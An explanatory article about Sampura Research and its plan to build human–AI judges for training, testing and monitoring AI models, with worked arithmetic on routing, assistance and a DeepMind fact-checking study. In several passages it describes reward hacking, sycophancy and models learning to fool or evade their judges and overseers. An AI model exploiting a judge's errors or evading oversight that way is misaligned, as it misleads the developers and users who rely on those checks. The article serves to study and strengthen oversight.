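# Sampura Research and the effort to keep humans in the oversight of AI

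## How AI systems are judged, and what a human–AI judge would add

Former Google DeepMind staff founded Sampura Research, a London nonprofit, in 2026. Companies increasingly leave AI to check other AI, and Sampura wants to build judges that combine human and AI judgment.

A judge here is a person, an AI system or a combination of both that decides whether an AI's output or action is correct and acceptable. An agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by sending emails or running code) can finish its task correctly and still do something along the way that its user would never have allowed. A judge may have to examine a single answer, two answers side by side, or the whole record of an agent's steps, which may run to many pages.

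### Training, testing and monitoring

Developers use judges at three points in the life of a model. During training, the judge's verdicts shape the model directly. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the subject of a textbook by Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Raters, meaning people paid to judge AI outputs, see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From a large number of such choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score $r$. The usual assumption is that only the difference between two scores matters:

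$$\Pr(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Equal scores mean that raters should be equally likely to prefer either answer, and a two-point lead means that they should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices the raters made. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The reward model therefore stands in for the raters, who never see most of the answers that shape the finished system.

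That substitution makes reward hacking possible, in which a model in training learns to win the judge's approval without doing what its developers wanted. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on her work at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) compares this to a child who is told by a parent that there should be nothing on the floor and piles every toy on the bed. Training favors whatever scores well, including answers that score well only because the judge made a mistake. Random mistakes mostly slow learning down, but if the mistakes follow a pattern, such as taking long answers to be thorough or confident ones to be true, the model can learn that pattern. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) write in *Human-AI Complementarity* that unreliable feedback may reward misleading information and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

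The second use of judges is testing models before release. A simple script can mark questions with known answers, but many of the things developers want to know, such as whether medical advice was safe or whether an agent concealed something from its user, have no answer key and need a judge. A bad judge misinforms the people who decide whether to release the model.

A judge can also monitor a model in use, checking real conversations and actions and blocking an action or passing it to a person. The main difficulty is volume. Suppose a service handles a million agent actions a day, 100 of them harmful. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, and somebody would have to read through them to find the 100 harmful actions. A monitor also has to work fast to stop an action before it does damage, so a person can't read everything.

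### Why companies turned to AI judges

When RLHF was new, only people could give reliable feedback. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) describes language models that score or rank answers as a scalable alternative to human evaluation in RLHF, benchmarking and the testing of finished applications.

The plainest reason to use AI judges instead of people is cost. In *Lecture 7* of his textbook's companion course, Lambert estimates that human preference data costs $1 to $10 or more per prompt, while the AI equivalent costs less than one cent. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons cost at least $100,000 from people and under $1,000 from a model. The gap is widening because human labour costs stay roughly flat while the price of a given level of AI performance keeps falling. AI feedback also arrives much sooner, so a team can run its next experiment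 without waiting for a round of human ratings.

AI judges were bad at the job at first. According to Lambert, models became reliable enough to supervise training data with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, two OpenAI models from the early 2020s. Meanwhile, the job has become harder for humans, because outputs have grown longer and more complex with each generation of models, and a rater working under time pressure will miss things. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which Sampura staff wrote with academic and other collaborators, goes as far as to say that the human at the end of the chain is fast becoming the weak link.

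AI judges have only partly replaced human ones, though. Lambert reports that leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that benchmarks still need human labels to check the AI judge against. He also passes on a rule of thumb from the early debates that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. Noise is easier to deal with because averaging over many raters removes much of it, whereas averaging over many runs of the same AI judge leaves its bias unchanged. Since reward hacking exploits consistent mistakes, this is probably the best short argument for keeping some people involved. But it is only a rule of thumb, and people who read the same misleading answer can share a bias too.

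Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. It develops methods for supervising AI whose work is too hard or too plentiful for people to check unaided. Google DeepMind prefers the term "amplified oversight" because, as Jain and colleagues explain, "scalable" can also suggest merely handling many inputs. Researchers in the field worry that models will reach a point where they produce work that their human supervisors can no longer evaluate. Ordinary RLHF assumes that people can more or less evaluate what a model produces.

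Researchers have proposed several ways around this. An AI critic can point out flaws in an answer to the person judging it. Two AI systems can argue opposite sides in front of a human. In Constitutional AI, a model judges outputs against principles that people have written down. Researchers can study such methods before the crossing point arrives by building a small version of it. Bridgers describes a "sandwich" in which the raters are worse at fact-checking than the AI assistant, and the assistant is worse than expert fact-checkers. The experts supply the right answers, and the experimenters measure how close the raters and the assistant can get to them by working together.

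### Complementarity

The case for a combined judge starts from the possibility that people and AI make different mistakes. Complementarity means that people and AI together are more accurate than either alone. This is a demanding standard. If an AI judge is right 80% of the time and its help raises a rater's accuracy from 70% to 78%, the rater has improved a great deal, but the team is still less accurate than the AI alone.

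Shi and colleagues break the question down as follows. For each item, let $A = 1$ if the AI is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $H$ record the same for the human answer (which may be the vote of a small committee). The opportunity is the share of items on which the human is right and the AI wrong. The risk is the share on which it is the other way round:

$$\Omega = \Pr(H = 1, A = 0), \qquad R = \Pr(H = 0, A = 1)$$

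An oracle router picks the correct answer whenever either the human or the AI has it. Its accuracy is the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity, $\Pr(A = 1) + \Omega$, which equals the human's accuracy plus the risk, $\Pr(H = 1) + R$. The oracle's gain over the better of the two sources is therefore the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, $\min\{\Omega, R\}$.

An invented example shows how the pieces fit. Suppose a human and an AI each judge the same 100 items, with these results:

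| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| Human wrong | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The AI gets 80 of 100 items right and the human gets 70. The human is right on 8 items that the AI gets wrong (the opportunity), and the AI is right on 18 that the human gets wrong (the risk). An oracle that picks the correct answer whenever either of them has it scores 88, 8 more than the AI. Both get the other 12 items wrong, so choosing between their answers can't help there.

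A real router has no answer key and can detect only that the human and the AI disagree on 26 items. If it can't tell the 8 where the human is right from the 18 where the AI is right, sending a fraction $p$ of the 26 to the human gains $8p$ correct answers on average and loses $18p$. The average score is then $80 - 10p$, or 75 if the router flips a coin over each disagreement. It does best by setting $p$ to zero and always using the AI, which only matches the AI's own score of 80. To score above 80 on average, it must send the 8 to the human at more than 2.25 (18/8) times the rate at which it sends the 18.

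The room for improvement depends on how much the human's and the AI's errors overlap, as well as on their accuracy. If the human still scored 70 and the AI 80, but their errors were statistically independent, both would fail on only 6 items (30% of 20%) and the oracle would score 94. If instead the human failed on every item that the AI failed on, the oracle would score 80 and there would be no point in asking the human. Shi and colleagues measure the overlap as excess joint error, the share of items that both get wrong minus the share that independence would predict. In the table it is 12 minus 6, or 6 percentage points.

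The oracle score is also generous because it counts lucky guesses. Suppose that every question is yes-or-no and that coin flips replace the human's answers. The coin will be right on about 10 of the AI's 20 errors, so the oracle score rises to 90, higher than with the real human. Some of any measured opportunity may be luck of this kind, which no router could identify in advance. A good router requires a large opportunity, but a large opportunity is weaker evidence than it seems that anyone can build one.

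All these quantities measure accuracy on a fixed set of items with known answers. Training a model against a judge is in effect a search for items the judge gets wrong, and average accuracy does not measure how well the judge withstands that search. Jain and colleagues suggest that a human–AI team might resist reward hacking better than either alone, because a trick that exploits the weaknesses of one may not work on the other. If so, a combined judge could be worth having even if it were no more accurate on ordinary items, but showing this would take a different experiment from counting correct answers.

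### Routing and assistance

The two main ways to combine human and AI judgment are routing and assistance. Routing, which the papers call "hybridization", means choosing between the human's and the AI's answer for each item. Assistance means showing a rater AI-generated material before they decide.

Most routers rely on confidence, a number for how likely a judge's answer is to be right. A judge can state this number directly. An AI's confidence can also be measured by asking it the same question many times. If 40 answers out of 50 agree, the confidence is 80%. The simplest router keeps the AI's answer when its confidence is above some threshold and asks a person otherwise. This saves money because people see only the doubtful items. People can be less accurate than the AI overall and still improve the result, so long as they are more accurate on the items they see. In the invented example,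 suppose the AI has low confidence on 25 items and is right on 10 of those. A human who gets 13 of the 25 right raises the total from 80 to 83. This kind of router cannot fix errors the AI makes with high confidence, because no person sees those items.

Confidence can be good in two senses. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so answers given with 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If an AI is right on 80 of 100 items and reports 80% confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and a router can't use its confidence to pick out the errors. If it instead reports 99% when it is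 right and 98% when it is wrong, it is very badly calibrated, but its AUROC is 1 and a threshold between the two numbers would catch every error. Calibration still matters when a router compares a person's confidence with an AI's, because the two need a common scale. But rescaling one judge's numbers without changing their order doesn't change that judge's AUROC.

Assistance changes the rater's own answer. The AI might show the rater its verdict, its reasons, a list of possible answers, or only the evidence it found. The main danger is over-reliance, which means following the AI's advice when it is wrong and the person would have done better alone. The opposite failure is ignoring good advice. An average can hide both, so Bridgers recommends separating the items the AI got right from those it got wrong.

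In the invented example, the unassisted human is right on 62 of the 80 items that the AI gets right and on 8 of the 20 that it gets wrong. Suppose seeing the AI's verdicts changes these to 72 and 3. The human's score rises from 70 to 75, but the opportunity falls from 8 items to 3, so even an oracle could reach only 83, down from 88. Assistance and routing can therefore work against each other, because a router has less to choose between as the rater's answers become more like the AI's.

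## The founding of Sampura Research and its plan

Rishub Jain started Sampura with Joshua Jacob after about three years of work on combining human and AI judgment. He did the first part of that work at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, and much of the rest with volunteers in his spare time.

### From AlphaFold to human–AI teams

In spring 2026 Jain wrote on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, that he had spent about seven years at DeepMind, two on scalable oversight and five on projects such as AlphaFold 2 and 3. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received a Nobel Prize for it in 2024. Jain's website lists the 2021 *Nature* paper that described the system and two 2017 papers on machines that interact with people, one of them about a robot that plays a speech-controlled game with children.

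Jain moved to DeepMind's AI safety team in 2023, according to *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle. He soon began to study how people and AI could check AI together. He and his colleagues tried this on fact-checking, and the human–AI combination beat AI alone by a modest margin. The small gain discouraged some of the team. Jain thought they had barely started, but his colleagues disagreed, and he left the team, though not yet the company. Bloomberg dates their paper to 2024, probably because Jain and colleagues posted a summary online that December. The full paper came out in 2025.

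Both sides of that disagreement could cite the same modest gain. It may mean that people and the AI mostly fail on the same items, in which case even an oracle router would add little and the skeptics were right to move on. It may also mean that the router missed most of a large possible gain, which is what Jain needed to be true. To find out which, he spent the next year or so measuring how much an oracle router could gain on many kinds of task.

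He did this through SPAR, a mentorship program in which volunteers work on AI safety research under an experienced lead. For the first project, in fall 2025, SPAR gave $16,000 and Jain added $2,000 of his own. Nine-tenths of the money went to people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and the rest went to running models. The project led to a May 2026 paper, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, in which Xu, Dahmani and colleagues write that the project would not have existed without SPAR.

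The second project, in spring 2026, was larger. SPAR advertised it as an attempt to increase complementarity in identifying harmful conversations. Jain led a group of 25 advisors and mentees who were to assemble tasks on which people and AI each scored below 70%, improve the methods for combining their answers, and build a free platform that other researchers could use to collect human ratings. SPAR gave $20,000, and Manifund records a further donation of $30,000. The project became the October 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, the first paper to carry Sampura's name. Only three of its 23 authors (Shi, Jacob and Jain) list Sampura as their affiliation.

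Jain left DeepMind in May 2026, according to Bloomberg. He first planned to work as an independent researcher and mentor newcomers. He asked the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving for a small grant to cover his research expenses. Jake Mendel, a program officer there, told Bloomberg that the funder encouraged Jain to come back with something more ambitious. The founders say they left because they could not pursue the work at this scale inside a larger laboratory.

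Much less is public about Jacob. He too worked at Google, and in late August Bloomberg still described him as planning to join. By October he was a senior author of the study and had advised the volunteers on routing, the rating platform and the choice of datasets. Sampura Research describes its founders in a job advert, *Founding Member of Technical Staff*, as members of DeepMind's alignment and human data teams. That mix of experience suits the plan, because a human–AI judge needs a steady supply of careful human ratings as well as good methods.

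DeepMind lost far better-known people in the same months. In June Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, announced a move to OpenAI, and two days later Jumper said he was leaving for Anthropic (Axios, *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, 2026). Fortune (2026), citing figures from Zeki, reported that DeepMind was hiring about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from roughly 12. Other staff were in open dispute with the company. The safety researcher Alex Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he resigned in July over its Pentagon contract, which he had fought from inside the company. In August Hassabis stepped aside to become chairman, and Axios reported the change alongside employee pushback and the high-profile exits (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*,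 2026). More than 1,100 researchers across the leading laboratories signed a petition asking the US government to help slow AI development. Jain had taken part in the drive to unionize DeepMind's London staff and in warnings about military uses of AI, but the founders don't present Sampura as a protest. Jacob told Bloomberg that it was less concerned with particular harms than with overseeing future models, however capable they become.

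### Money and staff

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety research. It has given more than $4 billion since 2014 to causes that also include global health and biosecurity, according to a University of Waterloo notice about another of its grants, *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025).

Sampura's founders and Bloomberg have given different figures for its grant. In their announcement and job advert, the founders put it at $11 million, with $7 million for the first year and another $4 million pledged. Bloomberg reported $6.5 million raised and $4.2 million pledged, for 18 months of work. Neither the founders nor Bloomberg explained the difference. Rounding could account for the amounts, since $6.5 million, $4.2 million and their total of $10.7 million round to $7 million, $4 million and $11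 million. The periods are harder to reconcile. Spread evenly over 18 months, $10.7 million is about $7.1 million a year, close to the founders' first-year figure, but Sampura would then need some of the pledged money before the first year ended.

This is a lot of money from one source for a new organization. The Waterloo grant was $412,500 over two years for a team led by two professors. FAR.AI, an established safety nonprofit, raised more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, but from at least five funders. Sampura has named no other large backer it could turn to if Coefficient Giving lost interest in human–AI judges.

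Sampura Research has budgeted roughly $1 million a quarter for computing and human data, for a team of fewer than ten. The change from the volunteer projects is easiest to see side by side:

| | Fall 2025 project | Spring 2026 project | Sampura's first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $18,000 | $50,000 | about $7 million |
| Human raters | about $16,000 | $31,000 | within the $4 million below |
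| Running models | about $2,000 | $9,500 | within the $4 million below |
| Computing and human data together | $18,000 | about $46,000 | about $4 million |

The spring figures are planned spending and combine the SPAR money with the donation. The last row includes $5,000 for further training of models and $500 for hosting the rating platform.

Raters in the October study received $15 for a session of about an hour. At that rate, half of each quarter's $1 million would buy about 33,000 hours of judging before fees. Experts would cost much more, and Sampura will probably need them as the outputs become harder to judge.

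That leaves about $3 million of the first year's money for salaries and everything else. Salaries range from £100,000 for junior staff to £290,000 for the most senior. Eight people at £200,000 each would cost about $2.2 million a year before taxes and overheads, so the budget is plausible. Sampura planned to reach that size gradually, with about two people starting in late September 2026, about two more in January 2027, and further hiring later that year, all on site in London.

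### Better judges first

The founders plan to spend their first six months building better judges. Counted from the August announcement, that period ends around February 2027, soon after the January hires start.

Their premise is that people will have strengths that complement AI's for many years, even as AI matches or overtakes them on most tasks, and that AI companies make too little use of those strengths now. They add that oversight by trusted people provides a layer of defense whose failures are uncorrelated with those of other layers. Taken literally, this claim is too strong. Shi and colleagues measured the correlation between judges' errors on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two judges fail on exactly the same items. Two AI models from different companies scored 0.60, while a panel of people paired with a model scored 0.41. So people add something that a second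 model doesn't, but they still tend to fail where the AI fails.

The founders also observe that most research on scalable oversight uses language models in place of human judges, partly because this makes experiments cheaper and faster. A commenter on the announcement found this contrast a strange way for Sampura to set itself apart, since the whole field exists to extend human oversight. The commenter asked whether the founders were simply accepting the higher cost and slower pace of working with real people, and judging by the budget, they are.

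In the advert, Sampura Research names two families of methods for the new hires to work on, human assistance and "learning to defer". Learning to defer is a form of routing in which the router trains on past items where it is known whether the human and the AI each answered correctly. The router learns from the items themselves when to hand over, so it can in principle catch some of the confident errors that a simple threshold misses.

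Shi and colleagues point out that the standard version of learning to defer assumes a person's strengths and weaknesses stay the same whatever the system does. But raters change with practice and when an AI shows them its work, so a router trained on unassisted raters may send the wrong items to assisted ones. Sampura will have to develop the two families of methods together, or at least collect fresh ratings whenever it changes what raters see.

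### The leaderboard

Sampura plans a public leaderboard that will rank human–AI judges against human reviewers and against AI-only judges built on models such as OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini. One aim is to find where human input is most valuable.

Shi and colleagues published a first version in October 2026, as a chart covering eight datasets. To choose them, the volunteers reviewed more than forty candidates and tested the promising ones on 100 to 200 items each. A dataset had to resemble a real oversight task and current or near-future uses of AI. Its reference answers had to be backed by experts or a curated answer key, and at least 90% of them had to be right. Its license had to allow the use, and the AI used for screening had to score below 70% on it.

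The 70% rule removed more candidates than any other. The screening model scored 95.8% on a test of spotting hidden backdoors in code and 96% on one about reward hacking. If the AI is wrong on only 4% of items, even an oracle router can add at most 4 percentage points, so the exclusions make sense for comparing methods of combining judgments. But because the leaderboard leaves out tasks where AI already judges well, it can't show how often a person would improve on AI in ordinary use, and a reader who took its scores as typical would overrate the value of adding people. It will also need new datasets constantly, since one that passes the rule this year may fail it next year.

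Ranking human judges also brings problems that don't arise with AI judges, such as the effect of the number of raters. If each rater is right 65% of the time on yes-or-no questions and they err independently, a majority vote of three will be right about 72% of the time, and a majority vote of seven about 80%. This effect nearly misled Shi and colleagues. On one dataset, leftover ratings from earlier work gave the unassisted group more than seven votes per question, against about three for the assisted groups, and assistance looked worse than it was until they removed the extra votes. A fair leaderboard would have to fix the size of the panel or, better, report what each judge costs per item, because a company will choose between a panel of people and many repeated runs of an AI partly on price.

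Small datasets also make rankings unreliable. The smallest of the eight has 106 items, so a score of 65% on it would have a 95% margin of error of about 9 points in either direction. The October chart favors the human–AI combinations, because for each dataset it shows the best-scoring of several, chosen after the test results were known. The luckiest of several equally good routers will tend to look better than it is, and the chart's margins of error don't account for this. A permanent leaderboard could avoid the problem by requiring entrants to choose their method before they see the test items.

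The rating platform behind the study is the most finished part of the plan. Raters see one item at a time and state their confidence on a five-point scale, and the software records how long each answer takes. The code is public, but the researchers withhold the ratings to keep the raters anonymous, which limits what outsiders can check. Sampura also needs to improve how it treats raters. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the October study had no ethics review, explicit consent procedure or content warnings, although some tasks involved deception and potentially harmful actions. By contrast, Xu and colleagues report that participants in the first volunteer project gave informed consent.

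### Use by AI companies, then specifications

Once Sampura has better judges, it wants AI companies to use them when training, testing and monitoring their models. It may first try the judges with third-party evaluators, which are outside organizations that test AI companies' models. Bloomberg reports that the founders also plan a product that would let ordinary people flag when an AI agent is going off course.

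Testing is probably the easiest place to start. A test before release may involve a few thousand items, and a developer can wait some days for people to look at the doubtful ones. Training and monitoring need more verdicts, or faster ones, than people can supply. Developers could address this with distillation, which means training a cheaper model to imitate a more expensive judge. Sampura Research lists experience with distillation for judges among the things it would like in applicants. A human–AI judge could produce a limited number of good verdicts, and a cheaper model trained on them could produce the millions that training requires. But that copy would be an AI judge, so a model in training could still learn tricks that fooled the copy and not the people behind it, unless people kept checking fresh samples of what the copy approved.

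The last stage concerns the specifications that judges apply, which are written accounts of what counts as correct and acceptable. The founders recognize that even a perfect judge will approve bad behavior if its specification is wrong or incomplete. Suppose a company's specification requires a customer service agent to resolve complaints quickly and politely, but doesn't forbid promising refunds the company won't pay. A judge that applies this specification perfectly will give high marks to an agent that makes such promises, and training will then produce more of them.

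Sampura therefore wants to move on from judging, which produces a verdict, to what it calls generative tasks, where people and AI would produce something together, such as a better specification. It intends to add datasets for these tasks to the leaderboard and use them to improve its methods in the same way. This may be the hardest part of the plan. Unlike a verdict, a specification can't be checked against an answer key, so somebody has to judge how good it is, and the leaderboard would then depend on the kind of judgment it is meant to test.

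### Objections to the plan

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research center, doubts that a general ranking of judges means much. She told Bloomberg that the industry relies too heavily on general benchmarks and should develop evaluations for the particular ways people use AI. She compared this to medicine, where trials test a drug on particular patients, at a set dose, against one disease, and nobody declares it safe in general. She argued that it is unclear what a benchmark measures unless it is designed for particular uses.

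Neither founder answers her in the story. The October study supports her warning about averages. Shi and colleagues found that two ways of assisting raters each changed average accuracy by no more than about 2 points. Yet both raised accuracy by over 30 points on a dataset about fair treatment of different groups, and one lowered it by 26 points on a dataset of factual questions. A company that chose a judge by its average score could easily choose the wrong one for its own product. The October chart helps by giving separate scores for each dataset, but these still fall short of what West asks for, because a dataset of factual questions doesn't represent any particular group of users or what happens to them when the judge is wrong.

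One commenter on the announcement raised a different problem with the leaderboard. The founders speak of "hill-climbing", which means trying many small changes to a method and keeping the ones that raise its score. The commenter asked how they would make sure the score didn't suffer from the same specification problem they describe in judges. The founders do not appear to have replied.

Some arithmetic shows how this could go wrong. Suppose that a dataset of yes-or-no questions only just meets the 90% standard, so that one reference answer in ten is wrong. A judge that is truly right on a share $t$ of the items, and whose mistakes have nothing to do with the mistakes in the key, will receive a score of

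$$0.9\,t + 0.1\,(1 - t) = 0.1 + 0.8\,t$$

A perfect judge scores only 90%, while a judge that makes exactly the same mistakes as the key scores 100% despite being right only 90% of the time. Hill-climbing on this dataset would therefore push judges toward the key's errors. If those errors are typical human ones, such as believing a confident but false answer, the leaderboard would reward judges for a weakness that a model in training might exploit.

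Shi and colleagues fitted their routers without two of the eight datasets, then used those two to test whether the methods worked on unfamiliar tasks. This helps catch methods that work only on the tasks they were tuned for, but it can't catch mistakes that run through all the answer keys. Correcting those requires careful people to recheck the keys, especially where strong judges disagree with the keys.

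Another question was who decides when people disagree about values. The founders want the leaderboard to cover topics such as cultural bias, unsafe interactions with children and dependence on AI companions. A commenter pointed out that reasonable people could disagree on these and asked how Sampura would measure "value alignment". Another commenter asked about cases where what people say they want conflicts with what they choose.

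Sampura seems not to have answered these questions either. The closest thing to an answer is an older reply from DeepMind. In an exchange about the 2024 summary, Bridgers, writing on behalf of Jain and colleagues, described a process in which an AI drafts principles from what people have told it, people criticize the draft, and the AI revises it or points out where they contradict themselves. She argued that people must make the final decision about whether the principles are acceptable, however capable the AI becomes. Her argument leaves open which people should decide, and the commenters' examples are hard because people disagree about them.

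In the October study, Shi and colleagues had in practice already chosen whose judgment counts as right, and they chose differently for each dataset. For the dataset on emotionally sensitive conversations, the right answer was whatever the original participant preferred. For the dataset on treating groups differently, they based the questions on legislation and medical sources. Both choices are defensible, but they give authority to very different parties, and neither obviously suits the case of a lonely user who prefers a companion app that makes him more dependent on it. If his preference is the right answer, a judge that objects to the dependence counts as wrong. Sampura could publish whose judgment the answers in each dataset represent, and report how much people disagreed instead of forcing one right answer on every item.

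The remaining objection is that better judges might speed up AI capabilities as much as safety. Training improves whatever a judge can reliably reward, and a judge that is better at spotting flawed arguments can help make models smarter as well as honest. The founders say they aim to help safety more than capabilities, but they also say their methods must carry over to datasets that focus on capabilities. A commenter called these two statements directly opposed. The commenter added that someone might think advancing both at the same speed is still good on balance, but that this subtler claim needs its own argument.

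This objection, too, seems to have no published reply, and the commenter is mostly right to doubt that the work will favor safety. The volunteers did lean toward safety in choosing datasets, and dropped one partly because it tested capabilities instead of recording how people use AI. But a better estimate of an AI's confidence is as useful for mathematics as for detecting deception. Cost may favor safety slightly, because developers can often check mathematics or code automatically and have less reason to pay people to do it.

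### If AI proves to be the better judge

Jain and Jacob told Bloomberg that they were open to the possibility that AI will do the best job of evaluating AI, but that it was important to try to involve people rather than assume from the start that they have nothing to contribute.

The leaderboard will include AI-only judges, so it could in principle show that Sampura was wrong. But that result would be harder to see because Sampura will both run and enter the contest, and will choose tasks on which AI still does badly. Even if AI judges overtook human–AI ones on most oversight work, the remaining difficult tasks could show a benefit from including people for years. The record of excluded datasets would be the better guide. If a growing share of candidate datasets fail the 70% rule, people can help with fewer and fewer tasks.

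Jain has two further reasons for involving people, neither of which depends on average accuracy. He told Bloomberg that a model is less likely to learn how to evade its overseers if a person takes part from the beginning. Testing that claim would mean training one model against a human–AI judge and another against an AI judge, then comparing what each had learned to do undetected. His other reason is a "fundamental feeling that humans should have some oversight over the development of AI." Someone who shares that feeling could want people involved even if this made the judge slightly less accurate, but would then have to say how much accuracy they would give up.

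## The Google DeepMind fact-checking experiment

The modest gain that discouraged Jain's colleagues at Google DeepMind came from a fact-checking experiment. An AI checker alone correctly judged 87.7% of sentences. Combining it with human raters raised accuracy to 89.3%, and letting the raters see the evidence the AI had found raised it to 91.3%.

The experiment is much older than the paper. It used answers that Gemini gave in late 2023 and early 2024, when Google's app was still called Bard. In July 2024 Bridgers had no results to share yet. Jain and colleagues posted their summary on 24 December that year, released the full paper on 30 October 2025, and presented it in 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The AI in the study is therefore about two years older than the systems that Sampura's judges will have to oversee.

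### The sentences and the AI checker

Each item consisted of a user's question, Gemini's answer and one sentence from that answer, which the rater had to mark as accurate or not. In an example from Jain and colleagues, an answer about why some lakes are green names phosphorus and nitrogen, and the sentence to check is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." The full set had 1,918 items, sampled from real use of the app. The researchers chose single sentences over whole answers because they could get more trustworthy reference labels for them. Three trained fact-checkers labeled every sentence, and the researchers used the majority label as the reference. They dropped any sentence that at least one fact-checker thought contained nothing to check.

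The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained further on examples of good fact-checking written by people. It worked in five steps. Given a sentence saying that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, it would first split it into two claims, that strawberries contain the vitamin and that the amount is a significant part of what a person needs. It would then search the web for each claim and pick out the most useful quotes, such as that adults need 40 mg a day and that 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8 mg. Fourth, it would explain what the quotes implied for each claim. Finally, it would give a verdict on the whole sentence, rating it accurate only if every claim was accurate. A separate program rejected any output whose quotes did not match the web results word for word.

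The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded the outputs that failed the format check, which left about 33 on average. They took the majority answer as the AI's verdict and the share of usable outputs that agreed with it, always between 0.5 and 1, as its confidence. With 33 usable outputs, a confidence of 0.62 or less means that at least 13 contradicted the verdict.

The human raters were recruited through Prolific. The researchers screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. The raters completed a short tutorial, had to pass a comprehension quiz, and spent the rest of a one-hour session checking sentences using whatever they could find online. In the first wave, the researchers recruited raters for 800 hours of work and collected 5.32 ratings per sentence. The scoring slightly disadvantaged the human raters, because an answer of "can't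 confidently assess" counted as wrong. The AI always had to choose between two options, and a guess would be right about half the time.

### Routing the doubtful sentences

Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time on average. Their majority vote on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time, still well below the AI's 87.7%. The researchers then used the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and the human majority everywhere else, which raised accuracy to 89.3%.

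Only 280 of the 1,918 sentences, or 14.6%, went to people. On those, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The whole improvement comes from that difference:

$$0.146 \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

The published figures also fix how each side did on the remaining sentences, apart from rounding:

| | 280 doubtful sentences | Other 1,638 sentences | All 1,918 |
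|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.5% | about 92% | 87.7% |
| Human majority | 71.3% | about 82% | 80.6% |
| Routed judge | 71.3% | about 92% | 89.3% |

The AI's accuracy falls by more than 30 points from the sentences it was sure about to the ones it wasn't. The human majority falls by only 11. The doubtful sentences were harder for everyone, but much less so for people. (An appendix to the paper puts the first-wave majority at 84.7% instead of 80.6%. With that figure people would score about 87% on the other sentences, and the AI would still be ahead of them there.)

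Of the 280 sentences routed to humans, the human majority got about 200 right and the AI about 169. Routing therefore corrected a net 30 or so of the AI's 236 errors, roughly one in eight. It could not have corrected about 125 of the others, because the AI's confidence on those sentences was above the threshold. Even if the raters had been right on all 280, total accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%. A bigger gain from this setup would require a way to detect confident mistakes, and repeating the same question to the same model won't reveal an error that the model makes nearly every time.

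The 280 doubtful sentences needed about 1,490 ratings, at an average of 5.32 each. If the raters worked all the hours they were recruited for, they produced nearly 13 ratings an hour and spent about 117 hours on these sentences. That is close to four hours of human time for each of the 30 corrections.

### Ten ways of presenting the AI's work

Jain and colleagues then asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences that people already rated more accurately than it did. A rater who always followed a 60%-accurate assistant would do worse than one working alone. But the AI's search might still find a useful page even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

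The researchers ran ten versions of the rating task at about the same time, recruiting different people for 256 hours of rating in each. Raters in one version worked alone. In the other nine, raters saw some part of the AI's output in a blue box, with a warning that it could be misleading. Raters who saw quoted evidence could always see the search results too. The table gives individual raters' average accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences, both overall and split by whether the AI's verdict was right. "No clear change" means that the difference from working alone was not statistically significant.

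| What raters saw | All 280 | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7%, no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| Quoted evidence | 73.3%, better | 79.3%, better | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Evidence and reasoning | no clear change | better | no clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | no clear change | better | no clear change |
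| Verdict | no clear change | better | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | no clear change | better | worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8%, no clear change | 86%, better | worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | no clear change | 84%, better | worse |
| Debate between two AI outputs | 64.9%, no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

The paper is inconsistent about the first row, giving 69.3% in a figure caption, but 67.3% is almost certainly correct. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, and weighting 71.3% and 61.5% by how often it was right and wrong gives 67.4%. Quoted evidence therefore raised accuracy by 6 points, not the 4 that the caption implies.

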